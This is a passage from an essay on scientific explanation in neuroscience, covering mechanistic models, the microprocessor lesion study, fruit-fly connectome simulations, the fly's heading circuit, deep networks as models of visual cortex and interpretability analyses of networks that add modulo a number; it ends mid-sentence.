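The angle *θ* marks the neuron's position in its cycle of resting, firing and recovering, and each full turn is one impulse. The input *r* is measured from the level at which firing begins. *θ* comes to rest when *r* is negative but keeps turning when *r* is positive, and solving the equation then gives a rate of √*r* ÷ π turns per unit of time. The rate therefore rises smoothly from zero, doubling when *r* goes from 0.01 to 0.04.

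Ross argues that *θ* fails the 3M rule because it stands for the state of the whole neuron, not any of its parts. The canonical equation alone might only describe class I firing, but the equation and its derivation together show that the molecular differences between these neurons don't matter to the behaviour they share. A detailed account of a rat neuron would explain why that neuron fires as it does, but not why a crab neuron fires the same way.

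This explains well why the behaviour is so common, at least for firing near the threshold, where the theorem applies. The explanation still depends on models of the individual cells, which are needed to show that each cell makes this kind of transition. We also can't use the canonical equation to work out what would make a neuron leave the class. In Connor and Stevens's gastropod model, removing the extra potassium current makes firing start abruptly instead of slowly, but the canonical equation has no term for that current.

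### Does more detail make a better explanation?

Chirimuuta and Ross both attribute to the mechanists the view that adding detail always improves an explanation. Kaplan wrote that, other things being equal, a model explains better "the more accurate and detailed" it is, but he also said that 3M allows models to omit details that are unknown or would make the calculations too hard. Chirimuuta objects that these are only practical excuses, and that omitting detail can improve an explanation.

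Craver had already accepted that useful models leave things out, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that he denies holding the stronger view. In 2020 Craver and Kaplan argued that only relevant detail improves an explanation, and that relevance depends on the contrast someone wants to explain. The growth in the pool's activity is relevant to why a neuron's response levels off instead of doubling with visual contrast, while the transmitter may not matter. But the transmitter matters a great deal in explaining why blocking GABA greatly reduces suppression by a second stimulus in the fly but not in V1.

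This answer brings the mechanists close to Levy, who defended the Hodgkin–Huxley equations as a deliberate abstraction. A revised rule called 3M++ makes more room for abstraction in models of whole networks. The answer also greatly weakens the objection that a canonical computation has too many realisations for mechanistic detail to help. In his direct reply, *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation*, Kaplan denies that the variety of circuits implies a separate, non-mechanistic kind of explanation. Each circuit can have its own mechanistic explanation, just as there can be separate accounts of how owls and gerbils locate sounds.

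### Why this computation, and how this circuit

Much of the dispute comes from confusing how a V1 neuron divides its response by its neighbours' activity with why it does so. The first question is about synapses, currents and connections, while the second is about what the animal gains and what process led its neurons to work this way. A complete answer to the first could leave the second unanswered. If researchers proved that V1 works by turning down its own amplification, they would still not know whether it does so to save energy or to keep the network stable.

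Kaplan and Craver's rule is a sensible standard for answers to the first question, since the equation fitted the recordings equally well before and after researchers ruled out shunting inhibition as the mechanism. But Kaplan and Craver also hold that models in neuroscience explain *only* to the extent that they reveal a mechanism's causal structure, which seems too strong. Efficient coding can explain why a neuron has a certain receptive field without describing the neuron's circuit. Even the difference of Gaussians could contribute to such an explanation, because subtracting the light in the surrounding area removes much of what a neighbouring cell would signal anyway.

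Chirimuuta shows that the second question needs its own kind of answer, but mechanistic detail still matters because someone who wants to restore normalisation in a patient would need to answer the first. Researchers have linked faulty normalisation to epilepsy and schizophrenia, and a drug that acts on GABA receptors might correct one circuit but have no effect on another.

Brun, Konsman and Polger (2024), in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, suggest a way to keep both kinds of answer within Woodward's framework. They would count an explanation as successful if it correctly identifies what the phenomenon depends on, whether that is a synapse or the statistics of the images an animal sees. This standard is demanding because it requires evidence that changing the images, or the animal's task, would change the computation. A calculation of the best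 possible code provides a hypothesis about that dependence, which only experiments on adapting, developing or evolving animals can confirm.

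## A microprocessor and a fly brain: complete data without an explanation

Churchland and colleagues warned that a model "faithful in every detail" might mimic the brain without helping anyone understand it. Nobody has built such a model of a brain, but researchers have a perfect model of a computer chip and, since 2024, a crude model of a fly's whole brain based on a map of its connections.

### Neuroscience on a computer chip

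The chip is the MOS 6502, which dates from 1975 and ran early home computers such as the Apple I. A group of enthusiasts dissolved the casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, connect. They also wrote a simulator that reproduces the state of every transistor well enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated the simulated chip as a laboratory animal whose "behaviours" were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

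"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" studies a chip, the 6502, because engineers already know what a good explanation of it looks like. The 6502 fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two eight-digit binary numbers. There are 65,536 pairs of such numbers, but understanding the adder does not require memorising every sum. The adder consists of eight one-digit adders in a row, each of which handles only eight cases (two digits and a carry) and passes its carry to the next. Each one-digit adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

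Jonas and Kording first damaged the transistors one at a time, by forcing each one permanently on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each of three games. Damaging 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, while damaging any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. Someone could mistakenly conclude from this last group that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

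This would be true as a causal claim. Nothing else differed between the runs, so the experiment meets Woodward's conditions better than any drug injection into a monkey's cortex does. But no transistor in the chip has the function of running Donkey Kong. Suppose the damage leaves one carry stuck at 1, between the first and second columns of the adder. The chip will still get 1 + 1 right, because that sum produces a carry anyway, but it will calculate that 1 + 2 = 5. If Donkey Kong is the only game that does a sum like 1 + 2 while loading, it will be the only one to fail. Someone who knows about the carry can work out what will happen to a fourth game, or to Donkey Kong after a change to its program, but someone who knows only that the transistor is "for" Donkey Kong can't.

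Jonas and Kording next plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the most recently drawn dot on the screen, much as physiologists plot a neuron's response to a stimulus. A few transistors switched on much more often at particular brightnesses. The paper shows five of these, and none of them directly controls brightness. The stages of a game differ both in their pictures and in how they use the chip, so brightness and switching probably have a common cause, like the barometer reading and the storm.

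Correlations were misleading in another way. Most pairs among 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, but the patterns across the whole group were far from what independent transistors would produce. Binary addition shows how this can happen. When two random binary digits are added, the last digit of the sum is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. No two of these three digits are correlated, but any two determine the third.

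Finally, the researchers recorded all 3,510 transistors at once and used dimensionality reduction, which summarises many signals as mixtures of a few, to extract six patterns. They compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. Both findings are correct, and in a brain they would have looked like a breakthrough, but they don't show how the chip adds or what an instruction is.

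The simulator is a harder case than any of these analyses because people can use it to answer every what-if question about the chip. To find out what would happen if a transistor failed, they can change it and run the program. By Woodward's test alone, the simulator should be a very good explanation. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) gives a reason to deny this by defining reverse engineering as faithful summary, which rules out simply storing a simulation of the whole system. That seems right as an account of understanding, although a simulator might be all someone needs to repair a chip.

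### Is the chip a fair test?

Neuroscientists disagreed about the study from the start, including two of the three who had written the warning about perfect models. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Christof Koch praises its "good message of humility", while Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Sejnowski points out that brains, unlike a chip, vary in how they respond to the same situation, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and rewire themselves when they learn.

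Jonas and Kording answer that most of the differences should make the chip easier to study. It does the same thing every time and has one type of transistor, whereas a human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. This is a good reply to most of Sejnowski's list, but it is less convincing about organisation. Churchland and colleagues note that nervous systems evolved to do particular things, unlike general-purpose machines that someone programs for a task. The 6502 uses the same adder for every game, so it has no parts that specialise in one of them, while a brain may well have specialised parts, such as MT for judging motion.

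The games are also poor examples of behaviours. Nobody was playing them, since the simulation covered only the first few seconds, and loading each game uses many of the same operations. Jonas and Kording accept that the lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single operation. They add that experimenters cannot isolate one operation in a brain either, but the moving-dots task comes much closer to doing so than Donkey Kong does.

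The choice of function matters at larger scales too. In an earlier thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers hit with a hammer and finds that all those with faulty displays have damaged video cards. This is a much better result than finding a Donkey Kong transistor, because producing a display is what a video card does, but she still doesn't know how the card does it.

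The study shows that the methods can find tuning, rhythms and weak correlations like those of real neurons in a machine where these have little to do with how it works. Finding them in a brain is therefore weak evidence that they matter there, although the study doesn't show that the methods fail on brains. The misleading results are hard to blame on a lack of data, since Jonas and Kording had complete data on the processor.

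### A map of a fly's brain, and a simulation

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers spent a decade making the first one, of a worm with about 300 neurons, by tracing printed microscope images with felt-tip pens (Kyllmann and Keesey, *Connectomes*, 2026). In 2024 a consortium published *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, which maps about 50 million synapses in the brain of a female fruit fly.

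Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned a version of this map with 127,400 neurons into a working simulation. Every neuron follows the same rules. Its voltage *v* rests at −52 mV, and if *v* reaches −45 mV the neuron fires and resets. Otherwise, with time in milliseconds,

20 d*v*/d*t* = *g* − (*v* + 52)  and  5 d*g*/d*t* = −*g*.

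Here *g* is the input from other neurons. Whenever one of them fires, *g* rises by 0.275 mV for each excitatory synapse between the two neurons, or falls by the same amount for each inhibitory one. Under these equations, a single impulse makes a resting neuron fire only if the two neurons are connected by at least about 160 excitatory synapses, but about 25 are enough if the sending neuron fires 200 times a second. The 0.275 mV step was the model's only free parameter. The model's neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit.

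A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. When the researchers activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one run out of 100, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring. They then activated and silenced the neurons that responded to sugar, one at a time. Of these, 47 could make the motor neuron fire, and 14 of the 47 were also necessary for a normal response.

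To check such predictions, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. Of the 11 types that the simulation predicted would lift the proboscis, 10 did, as did four of the other 95. That makes 95 per cent of the predictions correct, but since most types don't lift the proboscis, answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. Of all 164 predictions that the team tested, 91 per cent were correct. Without this screen the figure is 84 per cent, which is probably fairer.

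Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons, which respond to low levels of salt, attracted flies to food. In the simulation, these neurons instead suppressed extension of the proboscis, except when the sugar signal was strong. Shiu and colleagues confirmed both results in real flies.

Another success comes closer to an explanation. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. From these counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate it, but in the simulation only the first did so strongly, and recordings from flies showed the same result. The second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit the grooming neuron. When the researchers silenced these three in the simulation, the second group could activate the grooming neuron too, though nobody had yet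 tried this in a fly.

We learn much more from these lesions than from the ones on the chip, because the researchers were asking about one taste and one movement, and about circuits that other experiments had already partly worked out.

### What the wiring leaves out

The simulation's mistakes are also informative. A neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis but had no effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third, which drives feeding. In a fly, Phantom probably releases the third neuron from inhibition. But every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so there was no inhibition to remove. The model also failed on a neuron that seems to rely on neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act far from any synapse.

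Kyllmann and Keesey give a longer list of what a connectome omits. The number of synapses between two neurons is only a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other. Software has to predict from the images which transmitter a neuron releases, and in flies glutamate can excite or inhibit depending on the receptor. Maps of chemical synapses omit electrical connections, like those that make the crab's pacemaker neurons fire together. They also don't show how excitable each cell is, which neuromodulators are present or how the synapses change with learning. A map of the crabs' wiring would not show the differences in conductance between them.

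The 2024 map also describes only one fly. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares it with an earlier, partial map of another fly. The strong connections were mostly the same, but connection strengths were surprisingly variable, even within one brain. Connections of more than ten synapses were reliable. The most common cell type in the mushroom body, which flies need for learning, was almost twice as numerous in the newer map.

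A connectome can still be a useful source of ideas. For example, two types of neuron in the fly's visual system have mirror-image connections. Each receives signals from one group of object-detecting cells and inhibits the other group, so the pair could work as a switch. The wiring also suggested that a fly's aggressive state should affect this switch, and Kyllmann and Keesey report that experiments confirmed this.

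### Giving the simulated brain a body

The 2024 map covered only the brain. A year later, *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* mapped a fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. It found that motor neurons are influenced mainly by sensory cells in the same part of the body, and that longer connections link these local loops. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) mapped the whole central nervous system of a male fly. When the final version came out in September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* described the map as the largest of any brain to date. It has about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026).

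Within days, people had connected the male map to Doom, Minecraft and a game about hitting blocks to music. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the music-game demonstration said the system was overtrained on one track and didn't generalise to others, so it hardly used what it "saw". In March, Eon Systems had shown a simulated fly walking and grooming, controlled by a model based on the female brain. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that this fly cannot form memories because the model's synapses cannot change.

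In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately absurd experiment to test how much a model's realistic walking proves. They connected the senses of a simulated fly to the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulation walked very much like a fly. The paper calls the result "biologically meaningless", because the trained network could make up for whatever the worm's wiring lacked. A model that reproduces an animal's movements may therefore not even be a how-possibly model of its brain.

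A better test is whether the model's internal parts behave like the animal's. The Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes work that Mason McGill and colleagues presented in November. They linked the wiring of the nerve cord to each of 96 leg muscles and to thousands of sensory bristles and other receptors on a simulated body. When they prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the cord became active in a pattern similar to that in living flies. Activating these neurons during forward walking made the simulated fly turn. The worm-driven fly could not pass a test like this because its neurons have no counterparts in a real fly.

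### How a fly keeps track of its heading

Researchers understand one circuit in the fly's brain much better than most. It tracks which way the fly is facing, even in the dark, by adding up the fly's turns. Heading is the integral of turning speed, just as eye position is the integral of eye velocity.

Rats have head-direction cells, each of which fires when the animal faces a particular direction. In the 1990s William Skaggs, Kechen Zhang and other theorists worked out how such cells might keep track of the animal's heading. They imagined the cells in a ring, ordered by preferred direction, with each cell exciting its neighbours and inhibition spreading round the whole ring. This network is called a ring attractor because its activity settles into a single bump that can rest at any point on the ring.

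A ring of eight cells, spaced 45 degrees apart, can store a heading as a bump of activity. At each step, a cell's new activity is its own plus that of its two neighbours, minus half the total for the ring, with negative results counted as zero. Suppose three cells in a row have activities of 1, 2 and 1 and the others are silent. The total is 4, so every cell loses 2. The middle cell gets 2 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 2, the cells beside it get 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the next ones out get 1 − 2, which counts as 0. The bump is unchanged, so the ring still stores the heading. Activities of 0.5, 2 and 1.5 also stay the same at each step, and they form the same bump a quarter of a place further along.

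To move the bump, the theorists needed a second set of cells that copies it and sends the copy back one place to the side. Suppose a turn adds a quarter of this displaced copy. Then 1, 2, 1, 0 becomes 1, 2.25, 1.5, 0.25, and the next step turns that into 0.75, 2.25, 1.5, 0. The centre of the bump has moved by a sixth of a place, or 7.5 degrees, and it will stay there when the turning cells fall silent. (The bump has also grown a little, which a real circuit would have to prevent.)

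In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman saw such a bump in a fly. They held the fly under a microscope while it walked on a floating ball, and imaged neurons that branch in a ring-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body. One bump of activity moved round the ring as the fly turned. The bump persisted in the dark but gradually drifted from the fly's true heading.

The bump might still have been a by-product, like the rhythms on the chip. In 2017 Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and colleagues used light to excite these "compass" neurons at another point on the ring. A new bump appeared there and the old one vanished. The eight-cell ring does the same. Adding a stronger bump of 2, 4 and 2 on the opposite side raises the total to 12, so every cell loses 6. This removes the old bump but not the new one. Other experiments that year identified the turning cells and moved the bump by stimulating some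 of them.

The wiring shows how turning moves the bump:

1. Each compass neuron sends an axon from its place on the ring to a second structure, the protocerebral bridge. The bump therefore appears there twice, once in the left half and once in the right.
2. Turning neurons in the bridge receive these copies. Those in one half fire faster when the fly turns left, and those in the other half when it turns right.
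3. Their axons return to the ring slightly to one side of where the signal came from. Axons from the two halves are offset in opposite directions.
4. When the fly walks straight, the two sets push equally and the bump stays put. In a turn, one set pushes harder and excites the compass neurons just ahead of the bump.
5. Inhibition silences the neurons at the bump's trailing edge. When the turn ends, the two sets balance again and the bump stops.

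Anatomists had seen the offset under light microscopes, and the map in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (Scheffer, Xu and colleagues, 2020) let researchers follow the connections synapse by synapse. The bump also matters to behaviour. Flies normally keep a steady course at some angle to the sun, but in 2018 Ysabel Giraldo, Michael Dickinson and colleagues found that flies with silenced compass neurons mostly headed straight towards it.

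### Knowing what to look for

By 2017 researchers had explained a good deal about heading without a complete wiring diagram of the fly's brain. They had an exact statement of the capacity, in terms of a single angle and how turns change it, and a design that could produce it. Many circuits could contain neurons whose activity correlates with heading, but far fewer would have a single bump of activity that survives in the dark and disappears when an experimenter creates another. The design also gave anatomists a reason to care about axons that return slightly to one side. These don't stand out among 50 million synapses unless someone already suspects that a bump has to move. Jonas and Kording say much the same about the chip, where they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them.

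*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* offers the fly's heading circuit as an answer to the microprocessor challenge. It works out the effective layout of a circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons, then searches for connection strengths that make it behave as a ring attractor. This shows that the layout can work as a ring attractor. But because the search was for a ring attractor, the strengths are a how-possibly account, and the answer came partly from a kind of theory that the imaginary neuroscientists studying the chip did not have. The fly was also an unusually lucky case, because its compass neurons lie in a ring and the bump of activity is visible under a microscope.

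In 2019 Rishidev Chaudhuri, Ila Fiete and colleagues analysed recordings from head-direction cells in mice. They treated the activity at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension for every cell, and the points fell along a closed loop. The activity stayed on this loop during REM sleep, when the mice had no landmarks to follow. This kind of analysis, called dimensionality reduction, also picked out the chip's clock, but a theory had predicted the loop two decades before the mouse study.

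Nobody has found an anatomical ring corresponding to the loop. The theory doesn't require one, since the eight cells in the example would work the same way if they were scattered around the brain, as long as they kept their connections. To find out whether mice have a ring of connections, researchers would have to record the preferred directions of many head-direction cells and then trace the synapses between those same cells.

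## Artificial neural networks: matching the brain and explaining a learned skill

Theorists had a design for the fly's compass before anyone observed it working. Nobody has a comparably clear one for recognising a face or a chair, so for more than a decade many vision researchers have trained artificial neural networks to recognise objects and compared them with the brain. If a network's units predict how neurons respond, does the network explain the visual system? And what explains the network's own skill, when nobody wrote the procedure it uses?

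### Predicting neurons from a network

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and, in most networks, replaces a negative total with zero. With weights of 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give a response of 2, while inputs of 1 and 4 give 0. To train a network, researchers run it on labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors.

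In a convolutional network, each layer applies the same small filters to every part of an image, much as V1 has cells for each orientation all over the visual field. Researchers compare the layers with the ventral stream, which runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The firing of IT neurons reveals what an object is, as well as its position and size. The usual comparison goes like this:

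1. Show the same images to a monkey and to the network, and record the neurons' firing rates and the activity of the units in one layer.
2. For each neuron, use some of the images to find the weighted sum of units that best reproduces its firing.
3. Use those weights to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
4. Take the median correlation over all the neurons and divide it by a "noise ceiling", which reflects how consistently the neurons respond to the same image.

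*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) gives a ceiling of 0.82 for one set of IT recordings, so a network with a median correlation of 0.57 would score 0.57 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.70. The recordings belong to Brain-Score, a collection of tests that covers V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour (*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, 2026).

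In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that a network optimised to categorise objects predicted about half the variance in IT neurons' responses, far more than earlier models. Its top layer predicted IT best, and a middle layer predicted V4 best. The network also predicted IT responses better than "ideal observers", models that receive each object's correct category and other attributes as input. Later studies matched the lower layers of such networks to V1. The filters in those layers came to resemble the Gabor functions that describe simple cells, although nobody had designed them to.

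Capturing half the variance may be better than it sounds, because one monkey's neurons don't predict another's perfectly either. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, cite an unpublished estimate that the correlation between animals is about 0.8, and conclude that the network captured about 87 per cent of the variance it could have captured. Their figures seem to imply about 77 per cent, because the network's correlation was about 0.7, and 0.7 ÷ 0.8 is 0.875, which has to be squared to give a share of variance.

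### The 3M++ criteria

Kaplan and Craver's 3M rule requires a model's variables to correspond to parts of the mechanism, but no unit in these networks corresponds to a particular neuron. Cao and Yamins argue that the networks can still be mechanistic models, because neuroscientists already ignore many details when they average spikes or compare animals. Their revised rule, 3M++, keeps the demand for correspondence but applies it at a chosen level of abstraction, with two further conditions:

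1. The model must run. Given new inputs of the kind the animal receives, such as the pixels of an unfamiliar image, it must produce the behaviour that researchers want to explain.
2. The mapping from the model to an animal's brain must be of the same kind as the mapping from one animal's brain to another's.

Two monkeys' IT areas do not match neuron for neuron, so Cao and Yamins provisionally allow a neuron in one monkey to be matched by a weighted sum of neurons in the other. Suppose one neuron in the first monkey responds to three images with 4, 0 and 2 spikes, and another with 0, 6 and 2. Adding half of each neuron's responses gives 2, 3 and 2, so a neuron in the second monkey with those responses has a match. A neuron that responds with 0, 0 and 5 spikes has no match, because no weighted sum of the two gives those numbers.

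These conditions exclude several kinds of model. A diagram of brain areas joined by arrows cannot be run, and neither can an ideal observer, because it needs the answer in advance. A single enormous layer could in principle compute the same function as a deep network, but it would have no stages to match with V1, V4 and IT. Another research group trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the input-output behaviour of one cortical neuron. Cao and Yamins reject it as a mechanistic model because its layers do not correspond to parts of the cell.

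Cao and Yamins accept deep convolutional networks as good, though imperfect, mechanistic models of fast object recognition. The networks show that a series of simple stages can do the task without feedback or precisely timed spikes. But whether they meet the second condition depends on how alike two monkeys' brains are, and researchers have not recorded from enough neurons to settle that. Cao and Yamins also suspect that weighted sums are too permissive even for IT, because such sums could turn a population with many face-selective neurons into one with few, although these neurons are a regular feature of the area.

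### What a high score leaves open

In 2022 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that networks can predict neurons' responses well while recognising objects quite differently from people. In ordinary photographs, an elephant's outline and skin appear together, so a unit that responds to the outline and one that responds to the skin will predict the responses of an elephant-selective neuron equally well. To tell the units apart, an experimenter has to make an image in which outline and skin conflict. When Robert Geirhos and colleagues put the skin of an elephant on the outline of a cat, people usually saw a cat, but standard networks tended to classify the image as an elephant.

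Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, describe a test of whether successive network layers correspond to successive brain areas. Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love mapped recorded brain activity onto a network's layers and checked how well the network then categorised objects. Activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when mapped onto a high layer. If early visual areas corresponded to early layers, their activity should have fitted better at a lower layer.

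Researchers still regularly use prediction scores. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) tests its models on 102 neurons in V1, 103 in V2 and 211 in V4. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) applies the same kind of fit to both human brain scans and macaque recordings.

Huang and colleagues give a new reason not to read much into small differences between scores. They start with a trained network and look for changes to its weights that barely affect its outputs. There are so many of these that they can make a long series of small changes, choosing each one to raise or lower the IT score. When they did this with the network at the top of Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, its IT score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, while its answers stayed the same for at least 94 per cent of images. That range of 0.101 is wider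 than the range of 0.074 across seven networks with different designs.

The range shrank to 0.039 on images and recording sites that were not used to choose the steps. This fairer figure is still about half the spread between designs. A network's rank therefore depends partly on which of many nearly equivalent sets of weights its training happened to reach, so a slightly higher score is weak evidence that one design is more like the brain than another.

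A success that is harder to dismiss came in 2019, when Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to design images that would drive particular V4 sites. Many of these images raised firing above the highest level that natural images had produced. Such a model can be used to answer what-if questions about new images. But the result doesn't show that V4 neurons produce their responses in the way the network's units do, because the experimenters changed the images and not the circuit.

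Colaço and colleagues, who include Craver, think the question of whether such networks explain vision is too vague. A modeller may claim that the brain has the same order of stages as the network without claiming that the two learn in the same way or have the same number of units. The cat with elephant skin is strong evidence against standard networks as an account of how people categorise objects, but much weaker evidence against them as an account of what drives V4. On this evidence, the networks are how-possibly models of fast object recognition. They may do more to explain *why* V4 neurons respond as they do, because the middle layers came to resemble V4 through training on a task that the brain also has to solve. This would be the kind of explanation that Chirimuuta defends for efficient codes.

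### Adding on a clock

A trained network also has capacities of its own. Researchers can record and change every part of it, as with the microprocessor in Jonas and Kording's study. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) warn that calling a language model "matrix multiplication" only redescribes what it does, and that finding the mechanism requires intervening on its parts. This kind of research is called mechanistic interpretability, and one of its standard test cases is addition modulo a number.

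People add modulo 12 when they work out from a clock that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end at 1. More generally, the sum of *a* and *b* modulo *p* is the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *p*. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that had learned to add modulo *p*. It represented numbers as positions on circles and added their angles.

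On a 12-hour clock each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. They add up to 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30, and 30 degrees is the position of 1. The network stores each angle as two coordinates, its cosine and its sine:

10 → (0.5, −0.866)  and  3 → (0, 1).

It can then get the coordinates of the total by multiplying and adding, because

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*  and  sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*.

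Here the cosine is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the sine is (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.866, 0.5) lies at 30 degrees. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. If the 59 numbers are placed in order round a circle, neighbours are only 6 degrees apart, and a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.994. The networks separate the answers more clearly by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. On one of these circles, consecutive numbers were 17 places apart, or about 104 degrees, so the same wrong answer would score −0.24. When the scores from all the circles are added, the right answer scores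 well above the others.

### The pizza

Nanda's procedure, which Zhong and colleagues call the "clock", has to multiply coordinates together. A transformer can do this with attention, a mechanism that weights each part of the input by an amount that depends on the input itself. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks whose attention always weighted both numbers equally. These reached perfect accuracy too, but by a procedure that nobody had described before, the "pizza":

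1. Place both numbers on a circle, as the clock does.
2. Find the point midway between them. For 10 and 3 this is (0.25, 0.067), which lies at 15 degrees as seen from the centre.
3. Double the angle, which gives 30 degrees, the position of 1.

The numbers 8 and 5 also add up to 1. Their midpoint is at 195 degrees, opposite 15, and doubling 195 gives 390, which is 30 again. Midpoints of pairs with the same sum always fall on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the pizza. A network can double the angle by using absolute values instead of multiplying the inputs, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and units that turn negative totals into zero can easily produce absolute values.

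Unlike the clock, the pizza cannot distinguish the sums of pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, which has no angle, and 2 and 8 have the same midpoint although their sum is different. In general, the pizza's score for each answer is the clock's score multiplied by |cos((*A* − *B*) ÷ 2)|. This factor is 0.71 for 8 and 5 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3, so the right answer's score exceeds the others by less when the numbers are further apart on the circle. Like the timing of Cummins's adding machine, this effect distinguishes two procedures that give the same answers.

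Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in the networks with fixed attention but not in the ordinary ones. They also intervened by removing some of the circles. With only one circle left, a pizza network got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent right, while a clock network with three circles still got every sum right.

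These results also show that a formula can fit a network's scores well and still describe the wrong procedure. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in the pizza network's scores, but the clock formula still accounted for 75 per cent. That is a correlation of nearly 0.9, higher than any score for IT in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

Neither account covers every network. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the procedures of those networks for later work. Their account of the pizza was also incomplete. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling step by checking the layer's output for every input, without working out how the layer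 does it, so "doubles the angle" was a filler term in Craver's sense. According to the later paper, the units together approximate an integral, each contributing a thin slice of the area under a curve.

### A more abstract algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem breaks a sum modulo 12 into two easier sums, one modulo 3 and one modulo 4. For example, 10 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1 modulo 3, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves 1 modulo 4, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9, and only 1 is on both lists.

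This can't work exactly for 59, because 59 is prime. But a unit in one of these networks responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and each circle puts the numbers in a different order. The right answer is the number that groups from different circles share. This holds whether the network then multiplies coordinates or doubles the angle of a midpoint.

Although this algorithm is general, it makes testable predictions. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of circles a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. They also trained networks to add modulo 66, which can be factored, and found that these networks tended to use circles that sort the numbers into exact groups, as the theorem does. In networks with one to four layers, replacing the units of the first layer with simple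 waves usually preserved perfect accuracy. McCracken and colleagues call the algorithm universal, although it is less clear how it applies to the networks in which Zhong and colleagues found no circles.

### When an algorithm explains a network

A description of an algorithm can match a network's answers without matching anything inside it. Causal abstraction is a stricter test, which requires interventions on the algorithm's variables to match interventions on the network's states. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

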